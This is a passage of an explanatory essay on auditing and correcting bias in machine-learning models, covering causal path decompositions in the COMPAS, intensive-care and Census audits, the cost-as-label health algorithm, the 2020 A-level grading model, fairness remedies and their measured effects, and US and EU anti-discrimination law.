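| Mediators | Juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of charge | Diagnosis, severity score, three laboratory measures | Marital and family status, education, work |
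| Cutoff | Risk above 50% | Riskier half of patients | Probability above 50% |
| Direct effect | Significant for the score but not for the outcome | White patients more likely to be rated high-risk | Men more likely to get the bonus |
| Effect of the cutoff | Pronounced on all three paths | Widened the direct effect | Widened the direct effect |

The COMPAS audit compares the effects of race on reoffending with its effects on the program's score. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the score but not on reoffending. The indirect effect was smaller for the score than for reoffending, and the spurious effects did not differ significantly. If the score were the best prediction of reoffending from all the variables in the table, race would have the same direct effect on both, so the program seems to have added a direct effect.

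This conclusion needs some care, because one effect can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is not significant. Also, "direct" means only that the effect did not pass through the offences in the graph, so the program need not have used race itself. It could have used anything associated with race that the auditors' records lack, such as a defendant's neighbourhood. Court records also miss people who reoffended without getting caught. If the police catch reoffenders of one race more often, the recorded outcome is biased, and a score that matched it perfectly would be biased too.

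Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the legal side with a hypothetical court hearing and a hypothetical audit by ProPublica, the news organisation that had investigated COMPAS in 2016. The court accepts the indirect and spurious effects as a *business necessity*, a doctrine that lets an organisation use variables correlated with race if they are relevant to its work, but the direct effect breaks the court's rules. The court has not said whether a cutoff may enlarge the effects it allowed, so the investigators prepare to raise this at the next hearing.

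In the Census data, the cutoff significantly increased men's direct advantage but not their indirect one. *Causal Fairness Analysis*, an earlier paper by Plečko and Bareinboim, analysed the same data, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. It estimated a direct effect of $9,980 (give or take $1,049), an indirect effect of $5,126 and a spurious effect of −$1,675, which add up to $13,431, close to the rounded gap. The direct effect is large, but it includes every difference between men and women that the data on education, work and family do not record.

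In the intensive-care audit, the direct effect made Black patients less likely than white patients with similar records to be in the riskier half. The effects along the other two paths were negative, which *Mind the Gap* interprets to mean that Black patients were more likely to receive acute care. But negative signs mean the opposite under the paper's own formula and in its interpretation of the Census audit, so the direction of these two effects is uncertain.

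### An advantage that may come from who is admitted

The outcome in the intensive-care audit was death or a long stay, so the direct effect means Black patients did better than white patients with similar records. This difference disadvantages Black patients only when a hospital uses predicted risk to decide who gets closer attention. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, investigated why minority patients might appear to do better.

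They compared deaths among 38,844 white and Black patients at the Boston hospital, and among more than a million Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients at 181 Australian hospitals. The table gives the majority group's death rate minus the minority's, so a positive number means the majority died at a higher rate.

| Contribution (percentage points) | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders (age, sex and, in Australia, socioeconomic status) | +1.8 | +1.1 |
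| Mediators (such as diagnosis and severity of illness) | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The totals have opposite signs, but each path works in the same direction in both countries. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate, but they also had worse chronic health and more emergency admissions, which raised it. An audit of the totals alone would miss these effects. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026), which repeats the analysis on the Australian data for different lengths of time after admission, also finds large opposing effects that add up to a gap near zero.

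The direct effect occurred mainly among patients admitted for medical reasons, not for surgery. Plečko and colleagues consider a biological explanation unlikely, since it would probably apply to surgical patients too, and since Indigenous Australians and African Americans have very different ancestry. They suggest instead that minority patients have worse access to primary care, so they enter intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier, while only the more serious cases among majority patients reach intensive care.

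This is a form of selection, and small differences can produce it. Suppose 15% of serious cases and 5% of mild ones die, and the records don't fully distinguish them. If half of the white patients but only 40% of the Black patients are serious cases, the death rates are 10% and 9%. That one-point difference reproduces the whole direct effect in the American data, even if the hospital treats everyone identically.

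Some evidence supports the explanation. After adjusting for age, Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter for planned surgery. Plečko and colleagues divided patients into 12 groups by age and type of admission. The apparent advantage tended to be larger in groups where Indigenous people had a greater excess of admissions (correlation 0.45). Minority patients were also more likely to return to intensive care after leaving hospital, and this correlated more strongly with the apparent advantage (0.74 in Australia and 0.81 in Boston). Twelve groups is a small sample, and Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that differences in disease prevalence could also matter. But the explanation is more plausible than the idea that belonging to a disadvantaged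 group protects people from dying.

If this explanation is right, a triage model trained on these records could predict deaths accurately and still direct less attention to minority patients because of poor care they had received earlier. Retraining the model would not improve the earlier care, so Plečko and colleagues propose monitoring admission rates by area. In one part of the Australian outback, Indigenous people were ten times as likely as others to enter intensive care.

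### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how badly an assumption would have to fail to change a conclusion. In the simplest version, a hidden factor is either present or absent and has the same effect in both groups. It then distorts the direct effect by

(effect of the factor on the outcome) × (difference in how common it is)

where the difference is between members of the two groups with the same recorded features. In the invented intensive-care example, serious illness raised the risk of death by 10 points and was 10 points more common among white patients, which gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 point.

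By the same calculation, some audits are more fragile than others. A factor that raised the risk of death by 10 points would have to be only 5 points more common among non-Indigenous patients to explain away the Australian direct effect of 0.5 points. A factor worth $20,000 a year would have to be 50 points more common among men to explain away the direct effect of $9,980 in the Census data. No single factor seems likely to do that, although several smaller ones together could.

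Sometimes an auditor only needs to know the direction in which a missing variable distorts the result. The American records contain nothing on socioeconomic status, but the Australian records show that minority patients are poorer, which raises their risk of death. Plečko and colleagues therefore argue that adding this information would make the apparent advantage of minority patients larger. They also checked how much their results depended on missing data and on poor overlap between the groups. When an auditor knows nothing about the strength of a hidden cause, Plečko and Bareinboim suggest using upper and lower bounds.

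Sensitivity analysis does not help when people disagree about which paths are unfair. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, traces such disagreements to politics. People on the left tend to attribute disparities to circumstances, and people on the right to behaviour. They can therefore agree that race affects credit scores through income and credit history, but disagree about whether this path is biased. An auditor who reports only a total for "discrimination" has already decided which paths count as unfair.

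### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known audit in health care avoided most of these difficulties because the auditors had a separate measure of what the algorithm was meant to predict. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so an algorithm ranks the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm of this kind that affected millions of people, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

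The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients have better access to care and are more likely to seek it, so their care costs more than that of equally sick patients from racial minorities.

Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,500 to a Black patient's. If the programme takes everyone whose expected cost is at least $6,000, a white patient needs three conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs four, even though the algorithm predicts everyone's costs exactly. The real case was roughly like this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the model predicted costs equally well for both groups. More data or longer training would therefore have done little to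 fix the disparity.

The case fits both a causal and an optimisation-based explanation. On the causal explanation, cost is a bad measure of illness because race affects it through access to care, along a path that bypasses the patient's condition. This makes it an annotation disparity. On the optimisation-based explanation, the cost records were accurate, and the mistake was to train the model to predict them. In the four-term sum for the hiring model, the disparity is in the measurement term if cost is treated as the label, and in the objective term if recorded illness is treated as the label and cost as something the developer chose to optimise. Under either explanation, the remedy is to train the model to predict something other than cost.

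A new target could also be biased. People who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions probably understates illness among Black patients, though perhaps by less than cost does. Developers can compare possible targets before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a method called AEquity to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets, with a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients.

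*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, as they acknowledged. Their figures may not apply elsewhere, but the mechanism should operate wherever access to care is unequal and a programme uses spending to measure need.

### Was the A-level rule to blame?

The British grading model of 2020 seems to be a clear case of a biased rule applied to sound data. Before the pandemic, universities made provisional offers based on teacher-marked mock exams, and a standardised final exam then confirmed or overturned those offers. When officials cancelled the final exams, they used a model to bring the teachers' grades into line with earlier years, because mock grades usually run slightly higher than final ones. Grades rose on average at fee-paying schools and fell at state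 schools in poor areas. Some pupils with the top mock grade, A*, received a C and lost places at elite universities.

Stinson, who blames the model and not the data, adds that exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. The model's reliance on a school's record affected weak pupils as well as those hoping for an A*. If some of a school's pupils had failed in the past, the model failed the same percentage again, starting from the bottom of the ranking, whatever those pupils had achieved.

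One way to test this claim is to ask what a better rule could have done with the same data. Take a school with 20 pupils a year, where each pupil has a 1% chance of deserving an A*. The probability that no pupil gets one in three years is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. Such a school will often have no A* on record, and the model would then treat an A* as impossible there. A rule that combined the school's record with national results would treat it as unlikely instead, and one that also gave weight to a pupil's own mock exams could identify the exceptional pupil. Both rules would use information that officials already had, so Stinson is right that the model was to blame for the ceiling on individual grades.

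The evidence about social class is weaker. The complaint was that state schools lost more than private schools relative to their teachers' grades, but an accurate correction would have had the same effect if teachers at state schools had been more generous. Nobody took the exams, so the correct grades are unknown. Even the best predictor would probably have given higher grades to private schools, because their pupils had done better in the past. That part of the gap comes from unequal schooling, and a complete record of exam results does not make it fair. The model may have widened the gap between rich and poor pupils, but these figures can't show by how much.

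### Can an auditor switch someone's race?

Each path calculation sets A to another value, so it requires imagining a person with a different race or class, which the cost and grading cases did not. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, argue that one cannot switch a person's race or sex while holding the rest of the person fixed. On their view, a social category partly consists of the circumstances and treatment that go with it. For example, living in certain neighbourhoods and attending certain schools is part of what it means to be Black in America, not a separate effect of being Black. If so, an arrow from race to school misdescribes the relation.

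*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, quotes an example from Hu. Jamal is a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at Pomona, a predominantly Black high school. To judge whether an employer treated him fairly, a causal auditor needs to know how the employer would have treated his white counterpart, Greg. But it isn't clear who Greg is. He could be a white student at Pomona with the same grades. He could have a 3.9 average, to reflect the gap between Black and white students at the school. Or he could attend a different school nearby.

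An auditor can reply that each version of Greg corresponds to a different question. Giving him Jamal's school and grades switches only the direct path. Raising his grades also switches the path through grades, and moving him to another school switches the path through schools. The path-specific effects described earlier distinguish these versions, so the question is clear once the auditor says which paths to switch. This resolves the vagueness but not the rest of the objection, because the auditor still has to decide which version of Greg matters. That decision depends on what makes discrimination wrong, which no graph can determine.

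Another reply is to intervene on *perceived* race, for example by swapping the names on résumés. Lam cites a well-known experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that employers discriminated against applicants with Black-sounding names even though the résumés were otherwise the same. The experiment makes sense whatever race is, and its result is good evidence of discrimination. But it covers only the direct path, and names may also suggest an applicant's social class. This approach is also less useful where nobody's perception is involved. A patient's death, for example, depends on much more than what the doctors perceive.

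A third option is to intervene on something other than race. An auditor could ask how much the gap in deaths between Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients would shrink if both groups had the same access to primary care, rather than whether an Indigenous patient would have survived as a non-Indigenous one. This still requires assumptions about hidden causes, but it is probably the better question for choosing a policy, because a government could actually change access to care. It is less suited to a court deciding whether someone suffered discrimination, because the legal definition quoted earlier depends on the person's own race.

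### Why these audits rarely find training effects

All of these audits examine either a finished model or a single model that the auditors trained. The records contain the model's scores and people's outcomes, but not the scores a best predictor would have given, so the training term is very hard to measure.

For example, race could have a direct effect on COMPAS scores but not on reoffending for several reasons. The program may have used information missing from the court records. Its developer, Northpointe, may have built it with data from places where race and reoffending were related differently. Or the model may have fitted its data poorly for one group. Each would produce the same pattern in the scores but need a different remedy.

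To tell them apart, an auditor would need the developer's training data, and preferably the code. The auditor could then approximate the best predictor and estimate how much disparity imperfect training had added along each path. Retraining the original model for longer, or with another loss function, would show which choices mattered. A private company has little reason to allow this unless a court or regulator requires it.

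This obstacle did not arise in the intensive-care and Census audits, because Plečko and Bareinboim trained those models themselves. But in their main decomposition they assume that each score is already the best predictor, so they would wrongly count any disparity added by training as inherited.

Repeating the training matters even when the auditor agrees with the developer's choices, because the random seed alone can change the disparity, as it did in the speech-recognition experiment. An auditor who examines only one trained model cannot know how much of its disparity is due to chance.

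## Which remedies each account recommends, and how they have performed

Suppose a model reads scans for a disease and detects it in 85% of the sick men but only 70% of the sick women. The gap could have any of the causes discussed so far, and each calls for a different remedy. The evidence in the table comes from earlier sections, except for the evidence on hiding a patient's sex from the model, which comes from 660 training runs in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

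| Why the model misses more women | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors failed to record the disease in some women | Relabel, or predict a better measure of illness | Removing the disparity that Obermeyer and colleagues found would have raised Black patients' share of places from 17.7% to 46.5% |
| The training data include too few women | Collect more data on women | In the income data of Ceccon and colleagues, including women in training cut the gap from 21 points to 8, but a similar change to COMPAS made almost no difference |
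| The model relies on signs of sex that have an unfair association with the label | Block the path, or hide the patient's sex | Hiding the group helped only with presentation disparities and high separability |
| The loss or the cutoff favours men | Change the loss or the cutoff | Margin-control losses helped the worst-served group on three datasets, while a lower cutoff finds more cases but adds false alarms |
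| Training stopped before the model had learned the women's cases | Train longer | Minorities took 45% to 416% longer than the whole sample to reach 90% training accuracy in two datasets, but longer training can also widen a gap |
| The disease is harder to see in women's scans | Leave the model alone and improve the scans | Forcing equal accuracy often makes the model worse for everyone |

The wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if doctors missed the disease in some women, training the model for longer makes it reproduce their mistakes more closely. Some causes are fairly easy to test for. A second panel of doctors could re-examine a sample of the scans labelled healthy, or the developer could train the model on half of the women's scans and see whether the gap grows.

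### Blocking an unfair path

During training, Nabi and Shpitser choose the model with the lowest loss among those in which the protected attribute has little or no effect along the unfair paths. Chiappa and Gillam instead wait until after training and replace each prediction with what the model would have predicted if the attribute had been different along those paths.

Ashurst and colleagues warn that constraining the unfair path may shift the effect onto a path the developer considers fair. In their résumé example, reviewers give each of the two degrees 5 points but favour men. A model that cannot use sex directly then gives mathematicians higher scores because most of them are men.

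*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2025) offers a way to prevent this, which is to constrain the fair paths too. The attribute must have no effect along an unfair path, and along a fair path it must affect the predictions exactly as much as it affects the label. Training then minimises

average loss + λ × [(effect on unfair path)² + (effect on fair path − same effect on label)²]

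where λ sets how strictly the model must obey. The training program searches for the smallest λ at which a statistical test on separate data finds no violation.

In the résumé example, the degree has no effect of its own on the reviewers' scores, so the model has to give both degrees the same score.

| Constraint | Predicted scores | Squared error against reviewers' scores | Squared error against the true value, 5 |
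|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 for men, 4 for women | 0 | 1 |
| Direct path blocked | 5.6 for maths, 4.4 for statistics | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Direct path blocked, degree path held to its effect on the label | 5 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

Each constraint makes the model more accurate when measured against the candidates' real value, but less accurate by the usual measure, which compares the model's output with the reviewers' biased judgments.

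The same problem affects Plečko and Bareinboim's main finding, that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They calculate how much blocking each path raises the error and reduces the disparity, averaging over the possible orders of blocking the paths. In the Census data, blocking the direct effect of sex narrowed the gap in predicted salary by about 0.20 on a log scale and raised the typical error by at most 0.01. Blocking the indirect effect narrowed the gap by 0.15 and raised the error by 0.06 to 0.07. Blocking the spurious effect reduced accuracy somewhat and slightly widened the gap. They measure all these errors against actual salaries, which may themselves be discriminatory.

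Blocking the indirect path can make predictions much less accurate, partly because it can discard useful information. Suppose that men earn $2,000 more than equally experienced women, and that each year of experience adds $3,000. Men have one more year of experience on average, with a standard deviation of two years within each sex. In a linear model, blocking the direct path raises the squared error by 1, with pay measured in thousands of dollars. Also blocking the indirect path raises it by another 41.25, because the model can no longer use experience. Of that increase, 36 comes from ignoring differences in experience between people of the same sex, which have nothing to do with discrimination. A more flexible model could keep some of this information.

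Plečko and Bareinboim also explain why other researchers have found little or no trade-off. Those researchers often require equalised odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies, so the constraint may make predictions only slightly worse where they are already good.

### Fair policies that everyone likes less

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that causal constraints can harm the people they are supposed to protect. They consider a college with limited places, where people disagree about how much diversity matters. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

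P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the under-represented group, otherwise 0)

Each person has their own λ, which can be any number from zero up. Nilforoshan and colleagues call a policy *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another policy within its budget that everyone prefers, whatever their λ.

In an invented example, a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Well-prepared students graduate 90% of the time and others 50%. In the under-represented group 40 applicants are well prepared, compared with 60 in the other group. A lottery would admit about 50 students from each group and produce 70 graduates. Suppose the college instead admits all 40 well-prepared applicants and 15 less-prepared applicants from the under-represented group, and 45 well-prepared applicants from the other group. It would then have 55 students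 from the under-represented group and 84 graduates, more of each than under the lottery.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population, a policy is strongly dominated if it satisfies any of the following:

- *Counterfactual equalised odds*, which requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- *Conditional principal fairness*, which requires equal rates among similar applicants who would have the same outcomes if admitted and the same outcomes if rejected.
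- Path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for counterfactual equalised odds. An undominated policy has to rank applicants within each group and admit those above a cutoff, so with two groups the college chooses two cutoffs. These two numbers have to satisfy three equations, one for each type of applicant and one for the number of places, which they can do only by coincidence. The same argument works for ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

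The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how to rank the applicants within each group and on which ones are worth admitting, and that the applicants' values vary continuously. A weaker definition, *counterfactual predictive parity*, requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Policies that satisfy it are not always dominated, but they are in some common cases where the under-represented group has a lower average chance of graduating.

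Counterfactual fairness can even require a lottery, with the same chance of admission for every applicant. The highest chance given to any type of applicant must equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group. Because no one has a higher chance, the average can be that high only if all of those people have the highest chance too. If an applicant might have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have that highest chance. The same argument in the other direction extends this to all applicants.

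This result depends on an assumption that nobody can test. If belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers everyone's test score by exactly 10 points, the college can satisfy counterfactual fairness with cutoffs 10 points apart. If it lowers the average by 10 points but affects individuals differently, the college may need a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues reasonably think the second case is more realistic. But Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that no experiment can distinguish models that differ in this way. (Silva was answering a different criticism, that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.)

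Other researchers have responded by moving fairness out of the constraints. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) treats fairness as a property of the decision-maker's goals. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what it would be if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies can score perfectly on that measure. Nilforoshan and colleagues would put the value of diversity directly into the objective, though they admit that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people want.

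Another reply is that the theorem leaves out some people's values. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to reject an applicant because of race cares about more than the numbers of graduates and under-represented students. In the invented example, that person could object that the college rejects 15 well-prepared applicants and admits 15 less-prepared ones from the other group. So the theorem is a good argument against using causal constraints to help a disadvantaged group, but a weaker one against people who value equal treatment for its own sake.

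### Hiding the group from the model

With images, developers usually can't block individual paths, but they can try to remove all information about the patient's group. A network turns a scan into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and predicts the disease from that. In one common kind of *fair representation learning*, developers train a second network to predict the group from the representation, and train the first network to make those predictions inaccurate.

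Jones and colleagues call a fair representation *effective* if it removes information about the group that ordinary training would have kept. They call it *harmless* if it contains as much information about the label as the whole scan does. They argue that a representation cannot be both when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. As before, x_Z stands for the signs of disease in a scan and x_A for the traces of the group.

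1. Ordinary training keeps only information that helps to predict the label. If it kept information about the group, then x_A must have helped, so the training data are biased: P(y | x_Z) ≠ P(y | x_Z, x_A).
2. A fair representation depends only on x_Z. If it is harmless, x_A must add nothing in the test data, so those data are unbiased: P(y | x_Z) = P(y | x_Z, x_A).
3. Data with the same distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased.

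The first step assumes that training works as it should. Jones and colleagues accept that a model with too little data might use unhelpful information about the group, but they doubt this matters for large networks with large datasets. It may matter more than they suggest, because Puli and colleagues' model fitted its training data perfectly while relying on a shortcut it did not need.

The second step also has a gap. Suppose a marker reads 0 in healthy women and 1 in sick women, but 1 in healthy men and 2 in sick men, and that the disease is equally common in both sexes. Subtracting 1 from the men's readings gives a number that identifies the disease perfectly but contains no information about sex, even though calculating it requires knowing the patient's sex. This representation is harmless, and it is effective if ordinary training would have kept information about sex. The impossibility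 still holds when scans reveal the group and the label is more common in one group, because anything that contained all the information about the label would then also contain some about the group.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Jones and colleagues reused the eleven pairs of dataset and attribute from the earlier mislabelling experiment. On unaltered data, hiding the group either reduced accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven pairs. The losses were largest where separability was low, perhaps because signs of disease are then harder to separate from traces of the group.

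They then damaged one group's training data and tested the models on undamaged data, creating a distribution shift. They blurred half of the group's diseased scans to create a presentation disparity, deleted half to create a prevalence disparity, or labelled half as healthy to create an annotation disparity. Hiding the group helped the damaged group only when the scans were blurred and separability was high. It helped little with the other two kinds of damage, and where separability was low it made the model worse for both groups. As in the mislabelling experiment, the high-separability pairs were all chest X-rays, which may explain part of this pattern.

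Even the favourable case is hard to use in practice, because a developer needs unbiased test data to know that hiding the group helps. A developer with enough unbiased data could train on it instead.

### Levelling down

The model in the opening example could equalise its detection rates by ignoring 18% of its correct alarms for men. It would then detect the disease in 70% of the sick patients of each sex, and no woman would be better off. This is called *levelling down*. A constraint that limits only the gap between detection rates permits it, and training may result in it when the disease is harder to detect in women, because making the model worse for men is easier than making it better for women.

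Levelling down has happened in practice. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues on medical images, in which methods meant to equalise performance reduced it for every group. As part of a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as housing and jobs, to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the imbalance by the settlement's own measures, but also raised the cost to advertisers, so fewer people saw the ads.

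In simulations of an advertising platform, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found levelling down when competition from other ads was strong. A further constraint, requiring the platform to show the important ads as many times as before, prevented this and moved the burden of fairness from the users to the platform.

Remedies seem to perform differently on tables of personal records. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks, including prediction of income and reoffending. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, while the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. They call this zero-sum, because one group's gains came with the other's losses. A higher true positive rate does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a model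 can achieve it by predicting the positive outcome more often, which also produces more false positives.

Chen and colleagues then applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept that group's gains without harming the other group, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The share of people who received a favourable decision was only 1 percentage point higher on average. This is promising for a bank that can make a few more loans, but less useful for a college with a fixed number of places.

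### Changing what training optimises

*Reweighting* makes some examples count more in the loss. If women provide 20% of the scans, giving each of their scans four times the weight makes the two sexes count equally. *Worst-group training*, whose best-known version is Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It keeps shifting weight towards that group during training.

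The difference matters when one group's cases are harder. We can again use a model with a single weight θ. Its average loss is θ²/2 in the majority and (θ − 1)²/2 + 0.2 in the minority, where the 0.2 is error that no model can remove.

| Training | θ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, minority about 1% of the data | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
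| Worst-group | 0.70 | 0.245 | 0.245 |

Equal weighting helps the minority a lot and hurts the majority modestly. Worst-group training shifts the model further towards the minority, but this further shift hurts the majority more than it helps the minority. If the irreducible error were 0.6 instead of 0.2, worst-group training would set θ to 1 and ignore the majority's loss. A more flexible model could fit both groups well, which would reduce the conflict but also make the weights matter less.

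Results in medicine are modest. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested these methods on models that outline the heart in MRI scans. Group DRO improved the outlines for Black patients, but they remained significantly worse than those for white patients. Reweighting made the outlines significantly worse for white patients, and combining methods did not significantly reduce the bias further. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied reweighting and an equalised-odds constraint to a network that reconstructs the image before another network reads it. The constraint reduced the median bias between the sexes by 16.5%, but the results varied with the disease and the attribute.

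The broadest recent comparison is *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which tested 12 methods on seven image datasets. The goal was to narrow the accuracy gap between groups without making either group worse off than under ordinary training. Most specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, often improved both fairness and accuracy. The optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights mattered more than the network's depth or the batch size.

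The benchmark's ordinary model was chosen from many candidates by checking how well each one served both groups, so developers who ignore fairness can't count on the same results. Ordinary training with settings chosen this way is itself a remedy, but it requires group labels for at least some of the data. Earlier studies that compared a carefully tuned fairness method with a poorly tuned ordinary model probably exaggerated the method's benefits.

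One exception is *OxEnsemble*, which combines several models trained for both fairness and accuracy. On two sets of skin images, it beat ordinary training and every other method it was compared with. But researchers who propose a method usually test it in conditions that suit it, so an independent comparison would be better evidence.

### Separate cutoffs and lotteries

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and change how people use its scores. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 women have the disease. The model gives 100 women a risk above 50%, and 70 of them are sick. It gives another 50 women a risk between 25% and 50%, and 15 of them are sick. Lowering the women's cutoff from 50% to 25% raises detection from 70% to 85%, the same rate as for men, but adds 35 false alarms.

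According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the most efficient way to equalise approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates is to apply a separate cutoff to each group's scores from the best predictor. The paper extends this result to partial equality and to other goals, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

Before using separate cutoffs for men and women, the hospital should check whether the 50% cutoff was right for either group. If missing a case is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is 25% for both. Lowering it for everyone would also find more sick men, so the gap might remain, but the hospital would no longer miss patients in either group because the cutoff was too high.

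The loss from replacing a cutoff with a lottery depends on how good the predictions are. In the hiring-test example, where a degree is a very weak predictor of who will pass, a lottery would remove the 60-point gap between men and women and lower accuracy by only one point. A lottery would be far worse for the disease model, because a patient with a 70% risk would go untreated 30% of the time.

### What the law permits

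American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can defend such a rule as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

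In causal terms, Plečko and Bareinboim interpret disparate treatment as a direct effect of the protected attribute, while disparate impact can involve any path. Because a cutoff can enlarge a difference that business necessity allows, *Mind the Gap* proposes three rules for a path:

| Status of the path | Effect on the score | Extra effect from the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No business necessity | Must be zero | Must be zero |
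| Weak business necessity | Must equal the effect on the real outcome | Must be zero |
| Strong business necessity | Must equal the effect on the real outcome | May be anything |

In the earlier example, men's greater laboratory experience creates a 5-point gap in scores, and a cutoff of one half enlarges it to 10 points in decisions. If a court accepts experience as a business necessity, the strong rule allows the 10-point gap, while the weak rule allows only a 5-point gap. The employer could meet the weak rule by hiring each applicant with a probability equal to their score, but few employers would want to hire this way.

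In that example, being a man directly adds 2 points to the score, but the cutoff cancels this, so sex has no direct effect on who gets the job. The employer would still fail the proposed test, which requires the direct effect on the score and the extra effect of the cutoff each to be zero. For a court concerned with who was hired, the direct effect on the final decision seems more relevant.

Disparate-impact law has weakened in the United States. An executive order of April 2025 made enforcing it a low priority for federal agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But workers can still sue employers under Title VII, which an executive order cannot repeal.

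Disparate-treatment law also restricts some of the most effective remedies. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race or sex, a ban that probably covers many hiring models. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A college would therefore probably break the law if it applied the group-specific cutoffs supported by Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem to racial groups.

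In Europe, how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy can matter in court. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as justification for a practice. Their path-by-path calculation could provide evidence of that loss, though a court should ask whether the labels used to measure accuracy were themselves fair.

Reweighting, worst-group training and separate cutoffs all require data on who belongs to which group, and European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them once they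 have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. The exception covers only detecting and correcting bias, so a hospital would need a separate legal basis to use a patient's ethnicity in every diagnosis.
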